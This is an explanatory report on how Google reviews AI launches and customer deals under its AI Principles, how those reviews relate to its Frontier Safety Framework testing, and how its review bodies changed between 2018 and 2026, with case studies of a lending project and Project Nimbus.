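# How Google reviews AI launches and deals, and how those reviews connect to its frontier safety evaluations

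## Google's AI Principles and the two questions its reviews ask

Google builds large AI models, puts them into products such as Search and the Gemini chatbot, and sells businesses and governments access to them. Since 2018 its staff have reviewed this work against the company's AI Principles, a public statement of what Google's AI should aim for and avoid. Since 2024 the company has also tested its most capable models for severe dangers under a separate protocol called the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of what outsiders know about either process comes from Google.

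In an AI Principles review, staff decide whether a proposed use of AI, such as a face-matching service or a contract with a police force, is acceptable. They weigh its purposes, customers and safeguards. In a frontier evaluation, testers try to find out whether a model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone with few resources build a biological weapon. This is closer to measurement, although Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current edition, warns that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

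Answering one question does not settle the other. A model too weak to help with a weapon can still end up in a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly. Similarly, a homework helper can be built on a model with dangerous chemistry knowledge, and its good purpose does not remove that knowledge from the model.

### Project Maven and the 2018 Principles

Google wrote the Principles while employees were protesting against a military contract. In September 2017 it had signed an 18-month deal that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Until then the company had avoided most military work. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and a dozen or more resigned over it.

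The signers objected to the military use of the software, which interpreted video and, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

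Google gave in on the contract. On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, then head of its cloud business, told staff that the company would let the deal lapse in March 2019 and would not sign a follow-on contract. Google released the policy six days later, and it differed somewhat from the one the employees had asked for.

Google set out seven aims for AI. It should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be designed and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that fit the other six aims. Since many technologies have several uses, Google promised to consider how closely a technology was related to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one.

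Then came four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue:

1. technologies that cause overall harm, or are likely to;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone injure them;
3. surveillance technologies, whether they collect information or use it, that breach "internationally accepted norms";
4. applications whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

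Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, treated the pledge as vague from the day it appeared, and the wording supports his view. The entry on overall harm let Google go ahead wherever it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three entries were bans, but each depended on a phrase that somebody would have to interpret. For example, the text doesn't settle whether Maven's software, which labeled objects in drone video, was a technology whose principal purpose was to "directly facilitate injury". An employee who had signed the letter would probably have said yes, since the footage could feed into targeting. A defender of the contract could have answered that the software only sorted pictures.

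Google also said it would continue military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees had asked it to build no warfare technology at all, but it promised only not to build weapons. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), pointed out that developers of what she called dual-use technologies have to reckon with others, including the military, repurposing their work. She asked what responsibility developers still have after releasing a product.

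By December 2018 Google had a formal structure for reviewing new "projects, products and deals", with a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. Reviewers had assessed more than 100 cases, estimating how large, serious and likely the best and worst outcomes of each would be. After one review, Google decided to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy problems. None of the four prohibited categories plainly covered such a service, so the decision rested on reviewers' judgement. This suggests that, from early on, the Principles served as a basis for argument at least as much as a list of prohibitions.

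### The February 2025 rewrite

In February 2025 Google replaced the whole text of its *AI Principles*, which now has three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue and has not replaced it.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same test |
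| Weapons | None whose main purpose is injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose conflicts with them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Bias and privacy | A separate aim for each | A short commitment on each, under responsible development |

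Google's 2018 principles already included the weighing of benefits against risks, in almost the same words as the 2025 version. In 2025, Google removed the set of cases that were ruled out whatever their benefits. Concluding that a project was a weapon was enough for a reviewer to reject it in 2019, but a reviewer now has to argue that the risks are too great for the benefits, against colleagues who may rate the benefits higher. International law, which used to mark a limit, is now in a list of things to align with, next to "user goals".

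This also makes it much harder for outsiders to show that a company has failed to follow its principles. Under a ban, they only need to find a banned weapon. If the company instead weighs benefits and risks in private, they have to prove that it weighed them badly or never weighed them.

*Responsible AI*, the Google post that announced the change, kept some limits. It said the company would still consider whether an engagement needed custom research or relied on widely available technology, which was part of the old seventh aim. It also pointed to Google's product policies and terms of use, which prohibit illegal use, among other things. A ban on illegal use restricts less than the old list did, since a government can lawfully order weapons and much surveillance.

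Google gave several reasons for the rewrite. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published their own frameworks, so common standards now existed. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI, and Google believed democracies should lead, working with like-minded companies on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post does not use the words "weapons" or "surveillance". AI's general-purpose nature explains why a list of forbidden applications had become hard to police, because a model that anyone can rent is not designed as a weapon, but it does not explain why Google would withdraw a promise not to build weapons deliberately. The sentence about national security comes closer to explaining the withdrawal.

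Critics read the change as a retreat. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* described it as "reversing previous commitments". After Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* of a gradual shift that alarms critics. Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models, fought that agreement while working there. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the unit, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". The weighing test hasn't changed, but the text on weapons and surveillance has.

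Others have judged Google against the new wording. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of interviews by the BBC, reports that current and former staff doubt how much human oversight there will be at the moments that matter, although the Principles still call for it. Google's spokesperson replied that the company follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with the Principles. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned, said she had lost confidence that Google was true to its stated values. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she left over present military contracts and not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Her complaint was about how the technology is used, so testing what Gemini can do would not have addressed it. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same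 month, considered Google's governance too weak both for military deployments now and for the safe development of superintelligence later.

### What exactly is under review

A model, such as Gemini 4 Argon (2026), is a trained system that takes in text, images or sound and produces a response. An application, such as the Gemini phone app, is a product or feature that runs on a model. One model can serve many applications. The same Gemini family writes advertising copy and answers questions in Google Search, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The Frontier Safety Framework applies mainly to frontier models, which are those whose general capabilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Google counts later versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mostly from the same original training run.

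A launch makes a model or an application available to its users, as when Google adds a feature to the Gemini app. A deal is an agreement to do AI work for a particular customer. Maven was a deal, and so would be an agreement by Google's cloud business to provide a hospital chain with a system to sort X-rays. Before a launch, a reviewer has to guess what many unknown people will do with the product. When reviewing a deal, the reviewer knows the customer and the stated purpose, though the customer may find other purposes after signing.

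Deployment means putting a model to use, which can begin well before the public hears of it. Google calls a deployment external when it releases the model to anyone outside the company, even a handful of testers. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, not to the general public. That release was already an external deployment. An internal deployment stays among Google's employees. An everyday example is engineers using an unreleased model to fix their code. Google treats some internal uses as high-risk, including building its own security infrastructure and automating AI research.

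Product harm here means the ordinary damage a product can do to its users or to other people it affects, as when a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt herself. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists child safety, suicide and self-harm among the subjects of Google's content policies, and describes extra requirements for applications open to minors, such as parental supervision. Severe harm is the Framework's term for damage on a very large scale, as when a model talks an amateur through a chemical attack on a city. Google doesn't define a threshold for "severe" in deaths or dollars. The Framework's 2026 edition added a lower grade, "significant but not severe", with corresponding capability levels.

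These labels are a poor guide to how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it. A suicide is devastating for a family, but it still counts as a product harm because the Framework deals with large-scale harm that a model's unusual capabilities make possible. Product harm can also be large in total, since a slightly unfair feature with a billion users may do more damage than a cyberattack.

### Why keep the questions apart

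There are decent reasons to give these questions to different people. Google's original review team included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, who are well placed to judge whether a face-matching service is fair but not whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the other kind of work, with assessments of weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and loss of control. For earlier models, Google also brought in outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

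The evidence differs as well. Someone reviewing a use needs to know who the customer is, whom the use will affect and which safeguards the finished product will have. Someone evaluating a model for dangerous abilities at first wants to know what it could do without those safeguards. The timing is also different. Google says it assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, with an exception for some small, private releases, and assesses it again if its capabilities grow enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. New applications and deals keep arriving for as long as the model is in service, and repeating the full weapons tests for every minor change, such as a new button in Gmail, would waste the time of scarce experts.

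But the division only works if each set of reviewers knows what the other has covered. Suppose Google approves a model partly because filters in the Gemini app block requests for weapon recipes. Months later, another team builds an application without those filters, or a customer asks Google to loosen them. Reviewers who do not know that the approval depended on the filters may check the new use for bias and privacy, find nothing wrong and approve it without anyone rechecking the weapons risk. Evaluators also need to know what the application teams plan to attach to the model, because a model with a web browser and software tools can do things that the bare model cannot. Google says its testers try to add such extras to reflect the systems that people will probably build with the model. This is sensible, but it depends on the testers guessing correctly.

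Google describes the Framework as a complement to its wider responsibility practices, which address other risks in line with the Principles. In the Framework's one-paragraph section on governance, Google refers to clearly allocated responsibilities, to legal, compliance and safety reviews, and to escalation procedures. But it does not explain how the people who review a product or a deal learn what the people who tested the model found, assumed or left out.

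## Who reviews and who decides, 2018 to 2026

Where product reviewers and model testers sit in the company, and who can overrule them, affects whether the reviewers learn what the testers found. Google has moved both groups several times since 2018. A committee named in one Google report is sometimes missing from the next without explanation, so it is usually easier to tell when a committee began than when it ended.

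### The Responsible Innovation team

In December 2018 Google described three groups involved in its AI reviews. The Responsible Innovation team ran the day-to-day reviews and made the initial assessment of each case. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies and uses. The third group was the council of senior executives, which also made decisions that affected several products.

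Jen Gennai founded the team. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she had helped write the AI Principles in 2017 and had earlier led user research in Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's products. The team started with about half a dozen full-time employees from specialist posts elsewhere in the company and some part-time help. Google did 100 or so reviews in the first six months, roughly four a week. A team that small could assess a proposal, but it could hardly follow every project as the engineers changed it.

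So Google spread the work across more teams. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three tiers, as in 2018, but arranged differently. Product teams now formed the bottom tier, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The middle tier included the Responsible Innovation team, committees for areas such as cloud computing and hardware, a Health Ethics Committee created in 2020, and a Privacy Advisory Council that looked at every project. The executive council stayed at the top, but the senior experts of 2018 no longer had their own tier. By then hundreds of employees took part in some way, though most did not work for Gennai.

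The specialised committees could make decisions themselves. According to Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, the health committee and Cloud drew up policies for winding down two Covid-19 data services if their data became unreliable. Google added a separate review process for consumer hardware the same year. This put decisions closer to people who understood the product, but it also meant that any of several bodies could have carried out a "Google" review.

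The central team kept the important job of working out what the Principles meant. In 2022, for example, it tried out guidelines for reviewers on which "internationally accepted norms" the 2018 ban on surveillance referred to. With help from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, Google settled on four conditions for acceptable surveillance technology: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. These conditions still leave room for argument, but they let reviewers ask more specific questions than "norms" alone did, such as whether a team's face-matching camera is necessary.

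How much the team could stop is less clear. In the 2022 post, a review ends in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) lists no outcome harsher than "more holistic rework". Since difficult cases were escalated, in practice the team could probably delay a launch and make more senior people look at it, but not veto it.

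### The Advanced Technology Review Council

The executive council of 2018 became known as the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google described it in 2021 as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, but did not name them. The New York Times named two members in January 2023: Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs and chief legal officer. Google's descriptions don't mention any outsiders. Some of the people who weighed a launch's ethical risks therefore had a commercial interest in launching, but a committee without such people would have had trouble enforcing a refusal.

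The council heard cases that lower bodies referred to it, cases that would set a precedent, and very complicated cases. It could also make policy for several product areas at once. Google stated the rule most clearly in 2022, when it said that reviewers escalated new AI applications that "might affect multiple product areas" to the council, which made the final decision.

Google has published three of the council's rulings. In 2018 the council agreed to a proposal from Cloud's product reviewers to hold back general-purpose facial recognition, and told the team to concentrate on narrower tools. Cloud later developed one, a tightly restricted service that recognises a limited set of celebrities. It had to return to the council for approval before releasing the service, and the council approved it.

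In 2021 the council considered large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that underlie chatbots such as Gemini. It ruled that research could continue "cautiously" but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. The ruling came about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As published, it requires a review but sets no standard for the model to meet.

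Google says that LaMDA, a language model for conversation, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by late 2022. Several of these covered launches such as AI Test Kitchen, a site where people outside the company could try experimental applications. Google doesn't attribute the reviews to the council's ruling, but they are what one would expect if staff were following it.

Three rulings, all chosen by Google, are weak evidence of how the council worked over several years. In the facial recognition case, lower-level reviewers had already recommended holding back, so the council only had to confirm their recommendation. There is no published case in which the council had to choose between a product team that wanted to launch and reviewers who objected, which is the kind of case that would show how much the reviews mattered.

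The latest dated evidence of the council's activity is a meeting about Google's AI plans, held less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release and reported in the same January 2023 New York Times article. Google's 2022 post is the most recent of its accounts discussed here to describe the council's role. The governance chapters of the progress report for 2022 and Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) do not name the council, and the 2023 update refers only to "senior-management oversight". Google's February 2026 report does not include the council among its governance forums either. The council may have ended or changed its name, or it may still meet without publicity.

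Some important decisions are hard to trace because the reports stop mentioning the council. In 2022 Google was testing Parti and Imagen, two models that generate images from text. At first it blocked all images of people, even for its own staff, because of the risk of deepfakes, violent images and stereotypes. It later allowed images of people whose faces were not photorealistic, but still kept Imagen from the public. In 2023 Google weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and "agreed on an approach" that made image generation available with strict testing and filters. That decision set a precedent and affected many products, so under the 2022 rule it should have gone to the council. Google explains its reasons quite well in both years, but doesn't say which body decided.

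The rule may also have become unworkable. Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and most concerned putting generative models into products. When Search, email and a chatbot all use the same model, many applications "might affect multiple product areas". A rotating group of senior executives could not have considered each one carefully, so either reviewers read the rule narrowly or some decisions were made elsewhere.

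### The external council that lasted nine days

In December 2018 Google promised to add a group of outside experts to its internal reviewers. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose name is easily confused with that of the executive council. The external council's eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former American diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

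Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019 on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a summary of the discussions. The members would have advised Google, which did not offer them a veto or a regular role in decisions about particular launches.

Employees objected to James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 people signed a petition for her removal. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. On 4 April Google cancelled the council, saying it could not function as intended.

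Outsiders still took part in later reviews as consultants on individual cases. For example, when a team built a dataset that tracks land cover from satellite images, reviewers brought in BSR and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. Such advisers can improve a project, but Google chooses which cases they see, and an adviser on one dataset cannot tell when the company is handling a different case badly. A standing council with a right to publish might have noticed such problems, even without a veto.

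### The break-up of 2024

By the end of 2022 Google had enlarged Gennai's Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, which also checks whether Google is obeying the law. Google presented these changes as a sign of maturity. In 2023 it began making AI reviews part of its general system for managing business risks.

In early 2024 Google broke the team up. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Gennai had suddenly left as its leader and that 90 percent of the team had moved to Trust and Safety, within the global affairs division. Employees doubted whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. The account is short and second-hand, and it does not establish what happened to the other 10 percent.

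Google confirmed a move of this kind in general terms in *Building for our AI future*. It had recently put "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing AI. It was also moving the Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Google argued that these changes made responsibilities clearer.

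That argument has some merit. Trust and Safety already dealt with misuse of Google's products, so the reviewers joined people who could tell them how users had abused earlier products. But under Gennai the team's whole purpose had been to apply the Principles, and in Trust and Safety that work has to compete with fraud, spam and other urgent problems. AI Principles reviews continued after the team ended, and in February 2026 Google still described expert reviews of AI launches "guided by our AI Principles".

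The 2024 changes also separated product work from model work more clearly. Much of the product review staff was now in Trust and Safety, while responsible AI researchers worked in the same organisation as the Gemini developers.

### DeepMind's councils and the Launch Review forum

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain research group in 2023, had its own review body, the Responsibility and Safety Council. In October 2023, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, a statement for the British government, said the council had met regularly for more than five years. Senior DeepMind leaders sat on it in rotation. They reviewed test results and an assessment of a model's ethical and safety risks, then recommended whether the laboratory should continue developing or deploying the model, and on what conditions. DeepMind's Responsible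 Development and Innovation team worked with model developers on the assessment.

For several years, Google had two sets of reviewers applying the same Principles: DeepMind's council, for DeepMind's models and research, and the company-wide structure that Gennai's team served. Google DeepMind also mentioned a newer body, Google's Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives and assessed novel and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. Its work sounds a lot like that of the Advanced Technology Review Council, and it may have been a successor, a parallel body or much the same people under a new name.

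By 2025 DeepMind also had an AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In an April 2025 post on its approach to AGI, DeepMind said that Shane Legg, one of its founders, led this council, which analysed the risks and recommended safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran DeepMind's responsibility work, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council at the time.

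Google had given both councils a part in the Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. Under the February 2025 edition, if tests showed that a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level (a point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards), Google would draw up a response plan. One or more corporate bodies, such as DeepMind's two councils and a compliance council in Trust and Safety, had to approve the plan. This is one of the few decisions that Google has given to both product-side and model-side bodies, although the "and/or" in the text let Google use only one of them.

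In its February 2026 report, Google assigned approval of model releases to DeepMind's Launch Review forum. This is a stronger role than the Responsibility and Safety Council had in 2023, when it made recommendations. In describing the forum, Google does not name its members, give a voting rule, or say whether the older councils still advise on releases.

Applications instead go through the company's launch software, central expert reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. This separate process is probably unavoidable with so many applications, but it means the people who approve a Gemini model may never have met the people who approve a feature built on it.

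The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, which brings together members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, the sharing of AI's benefits, large scientific projects and international standards. The council cannot approve or stop a launch, but it gives some directors a regular occasion to discuss these risks, and the board, unlike any launch committee, can dismiss the chief executive.

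### August 2026: a new head and a departing team

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told employees that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Unless Google has moved the Launch Review forum, it now sits in an organisation whose head is responsible for both building the models and shipping one of the main products that use them. Neither man's message mentioned the forum, though Pichai wrote that the company had "to accelerate all this work".

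Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, from an internal email, that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into Global Affairs, the division that also runs the company's lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. The unit already worked on both severe harms and product harms, testing Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studying how chatbots affect users psychologically. Google planned the change for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

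Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported fears that the unit would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

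The worry about access seems well founded. Testers who work beside the engineers can hear about a new ability weeks before anyone writes it down, while testers in another division will depend more on what the engineers choose to send them. It is harder to judge whether the move makes the unit more independent. Inside DeepMind, the unit belonged to the organisation whose models it tested, so leaving could free it from managers who wanted to release those models quickly. But Global Affairs has to defend Google to governments, so it too has reasons to prefer reassuring results.

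Google's reply makes more sense given the 2024 break-up. If the product reviewers who went to Trust and Safety are still in Global Affairs, they and the weapons testers now work in the same division. That could make it easier for product reviewers to learn which filters a model's approval depended on, though somebody would still have to tell them.

It would also mean that product reviewers and at least some frontier testers answer to the same executive, the head of Global Affairs. This is likely but unconfirmed, because the evidence is press accounts of two reorganisations more than two years apart. Other frontier testers would still not answer to that executive, because some research groups stayed in DeepMind.

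Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* lists him as DeepMind's vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs, overseeing its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. If he held that job before the summer, one DeepMind executive already oversaw both safety governance and policy, and the August move was less of a break than its critics feared. If the title came with the reorganisation, it may be part of the same change. The profile does not list product reviews among his responsibilities.

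DeepMind apparently still decides whether to release a model, since no account of the August move mentions the Launch Review forum. If so, the testers in Global Affairs can report that a model is dangerous, but people who answer to Kavukcuoglu decide whether to release it. If the two sides disagree, Pichai is the only executive who clearly has authority over both.

| Body | Period | Question it decided | Power to block |
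|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation team | 2018 to early 2024 | Does a project, product or deal fit the AI Principles? | Could withhold approval; hard cases went higher |
| Senior experts | December 2018 | None; advised on technologies and uses | None known |
| Advanced Technology Review Council | 2018 to at least December 2022 | What to do with escalated, precedent-setting and cross-product cases | Yes; its decision was final |
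| External advisory council | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | None; would have advised on hard problems | No |
| Responsible AI Council | Known from October 2023 | How to handle novel and high-risk issues with models | Unclear |
| DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | By 2018 to at least April 2025 | Should work on a model continue, and on what conditions? | Recommended in 2023; could approve response plans in 2025 |
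| DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Known from 2025 | Which safety measures do AGI risks call for? | Recommended measures; could approve response plans |
| DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Known from February 2026 | Should Google release a model? | Yes; it approves releases |
| Application launch forums | Known from February 2026 | Is an application ready to launch? | Probably, but Google does not spell it out |
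| AGI Futures Council | Known from February 2026 | None; advises on long-term AGI questions | No |

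## How a customer deal is reviewed

A hospital can use a Gemini model to summarise patients' notes, and a police force can connect the same model to street cameras and a database of suspects, where a wrong answer can lead to an arrest. A review of the model, or of the general product that Google Cloud sells, doesn't cover these differences in use, so someone also has to look at the customer.

Google also gives up a lot of control when it sells to an organisation. *Google Cloud's Approach to Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaganovich, Kanungo and Hanssen, 2023) describes how customers of Vertex AI, Cloud's platform for building on Google's models, can tune a model with their own data. Tuning produces a small set of extra parameters that only that customer can use and can encrypt with its own keys. The customer also decides who uses the finished system, which databases or software to connect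 to it and, for most categories of harmful content, how readily the filters block a response. These terms are sensible for a hospital, which would not want Google reading patients' notes, but they mean that Google's best chance to ask questions is before the deal is signed.

### Google Cloud's two committees

The clearest account of the procedure is in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020). Tracy Frey, then a director in Cloud's AI business, wrote that Cloud had two separate reviews. One covered the products Cloud builds for customers in general. The other covered early-stage deals in which Google would build custom AI for a client, and it took place "well before they are signed". Its reviewers checked whether the project might use an advanced technology in a way that broke the AI Principles.

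Cloud had already examined its standard products and written an "alignment plan" for each, so the deal reviewers concentrated on custom and unusual uses. This saves effort, since Cloud could hardly hold a meeting about every sale. However, the deal committee might never review the sale of a standard image-recognition service to a police force if it involved no custom work. Frey's phrase "unique and custom use cases" is perhaps broad enough to include such a sale, but that depends on whether a salesperson thinks the customer is unusual.

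According to *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022), a committee nicknamed Iced Tea reviewed Cloud's products, and one nicknamed Lemonaid reviewed systems that customers wanted Google to build for them. One product idea was software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Google was wary of developing it, and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Cloud, pointed out that managers might use it to obstruct a union or a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents. In a case Lemonaid reviewed, a customer wanted to use the breathing and tone of voice of callers to its support line to measure how stressed they were. Google declined because such software could easily discriminate by race or ethnicity.

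Google's 2021 progress update describes the committees differently. The product committee was a diverse group from several functions. It assessed benefits and harms under each Principle, discussed the product live and agreed on a plan. The deal committee had four senior executives, who had to agree unanimously on every decision and escalated cases "as needed". Google did not say to whom, though the next level in its company-wide structure was the Advanced Technology Review Council.

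Because decisions had to be unanimous, three executives who wanted the revenue could not outvote a colleague who had doubts. The rule as written also applied to refusals, so one executive who wanted a deal could stop the other three from turning it down. Either way, if they disagreed, more senior people probably decided.

Much of this information is several years old, but Google Cloud (2025), a page dated August, still mentions risk assessments for "early-stage customer co-development opportunities", in almost the same words as the 2023 paper. The page lists its author as "DOME Test Author", so it may be a test copy.

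| Detail of deal review | Described in | In the 2023 and 2025 accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reviews custom deals at an early stage | 2020 | Yes, in general terms |
| Standard products mostly rely on the product review | 2020 | No |
| Four senior executives decide, and all must agree | 2021 | No |
| The committee can escalate a deal | 2021 | No |

Google presumably still reviews custom deals, but the available description of the four-executive rule dates from 2021 and may not hold for a deal signed in 2026.

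### The lending project

In September 2020 a financial services company approached Google Cloud with a plan to use AI to decide whom to lend to. It thought AI could assess creditworthiness better than other methods. Cloud had good commercial reasons to agree, because banks including Deutsche Bank and HSBC were already clients and it expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2021).

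According to Reuters' *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), the objection was that the system could perpetuate biases such as those around race and gender. A scoring model usually learns from records of past loans. If lenders used to turn away women who would have repaid, the records contain too few examples of women repaying, and the model may give similar applicants lower scores. Deleting the gender column does not necessarily help, because other details, such as occupation, can stand in for it.

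After weeks of discussion, the committee that reviews potential deals voted unanimously against the project in October 2020. According to NDTV, which carried the same report, the committee had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. That is hard to reconcile with the four executives in Google's 2021 update. A larger group may have debated each case before four executives made the formal decision. Cloud may instead have shrunk the committee after the vote, but that seems less likely because Kahn still described committees of engineers, managers and social scientists in January 2022.

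The vote followed several earlier ones. Google had regarded credit as a risky area for unfair algorithms since 2017. In 2019 Cloud's product committee decided against offering a general creditworthiness product because, with the technology and data of the time, it could harm people because of their gender, race or membership of other marginalised groups. The committee reached the same conclusion in mid-2020. Meanwhile, customers kept proposing custom versions, and the deal committee turned down "many of these", so it may have accepted some.

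Cloud then paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness "until risks can be appropriately mitigated". Google published no other condition for reconsidering. It did not say how small the difference in error rates between groups would have to be, who would measure it or when the committee would review the pause. The pause was still in force in late 2021, and neither of Cloud's later papers mentions the pause when describing how Cloud assesses risk.

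This is the best-documented deal that Google has refused, and the committees seem to have worked as intended. The deal reviewers had the product decision as a precedent, and repeated proposals led to a general rule, so they didn't have to argue the same case every few months. Still, the pause only limited what Google would build. A bank could presumably rent Cloud's standard machine-learning tools and train its own scoring model on the same biased records, without a committee reviewing it.

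### Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google announced that it would take part in Project Nimbus, a seven-year, $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. Two newspapers later obtained Google's internal assessments of the deal, so outsiders know more about the advice Google received on Nimbus than on any of its other government contracts.

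Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the Nimbus deal in the months before signing. According to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, they warned that Israeli agencies might use Google's services in ways that helped violate human rights, including in the West Bank. The consultancy BSR recommended withholding AI and machine learning tools from the military and other sensitive customers, as Google had done in other countries. It also wanted Google to check that customers were using the services as intended, and to write the AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons, surveillance or harming people.

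Google did not withhold the tools. Israel did not put the Principles into the contract, but it accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke the company's terms of service or acceptable use policy. The acceptable use policy forbids breaking the law and undermining people's legal rights.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) gives reasons to doubt how far Google could use that right. Google's first internal report noted that the tender let customers use the services for any reason that did not violate the law applying to them. A second report, written after Google had won, warned that the government's requirements would override Google's terms wherever the two conflicted. Israel could also extend the contract to as long as 23 years. When reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry whether Google could ever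 terminate the service, he replied that under the tender "the answer is no". Suspending one ministry is a smaller step than ending the whole contract, so both accounts may be right.

Google would first have had to discover a violation. The first report predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, and Google had no right to restrict what kinds of information the government, including its defence ministry and security agency, moved to the cloud. The contract also called for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. Some Google employees might therefore know about a harmful use while the company's reviewers did not.

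Google says that Nimbus is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. The Intercept reports that a separate contract covers Israel's classified work. But the Times found that Google expected $525 million from the defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, against $208 million from the rest of the central government. A defence ministry also needs ordinary services such as payroll and email, so the figures are consistent with Google's description, but they make it less reassuring.

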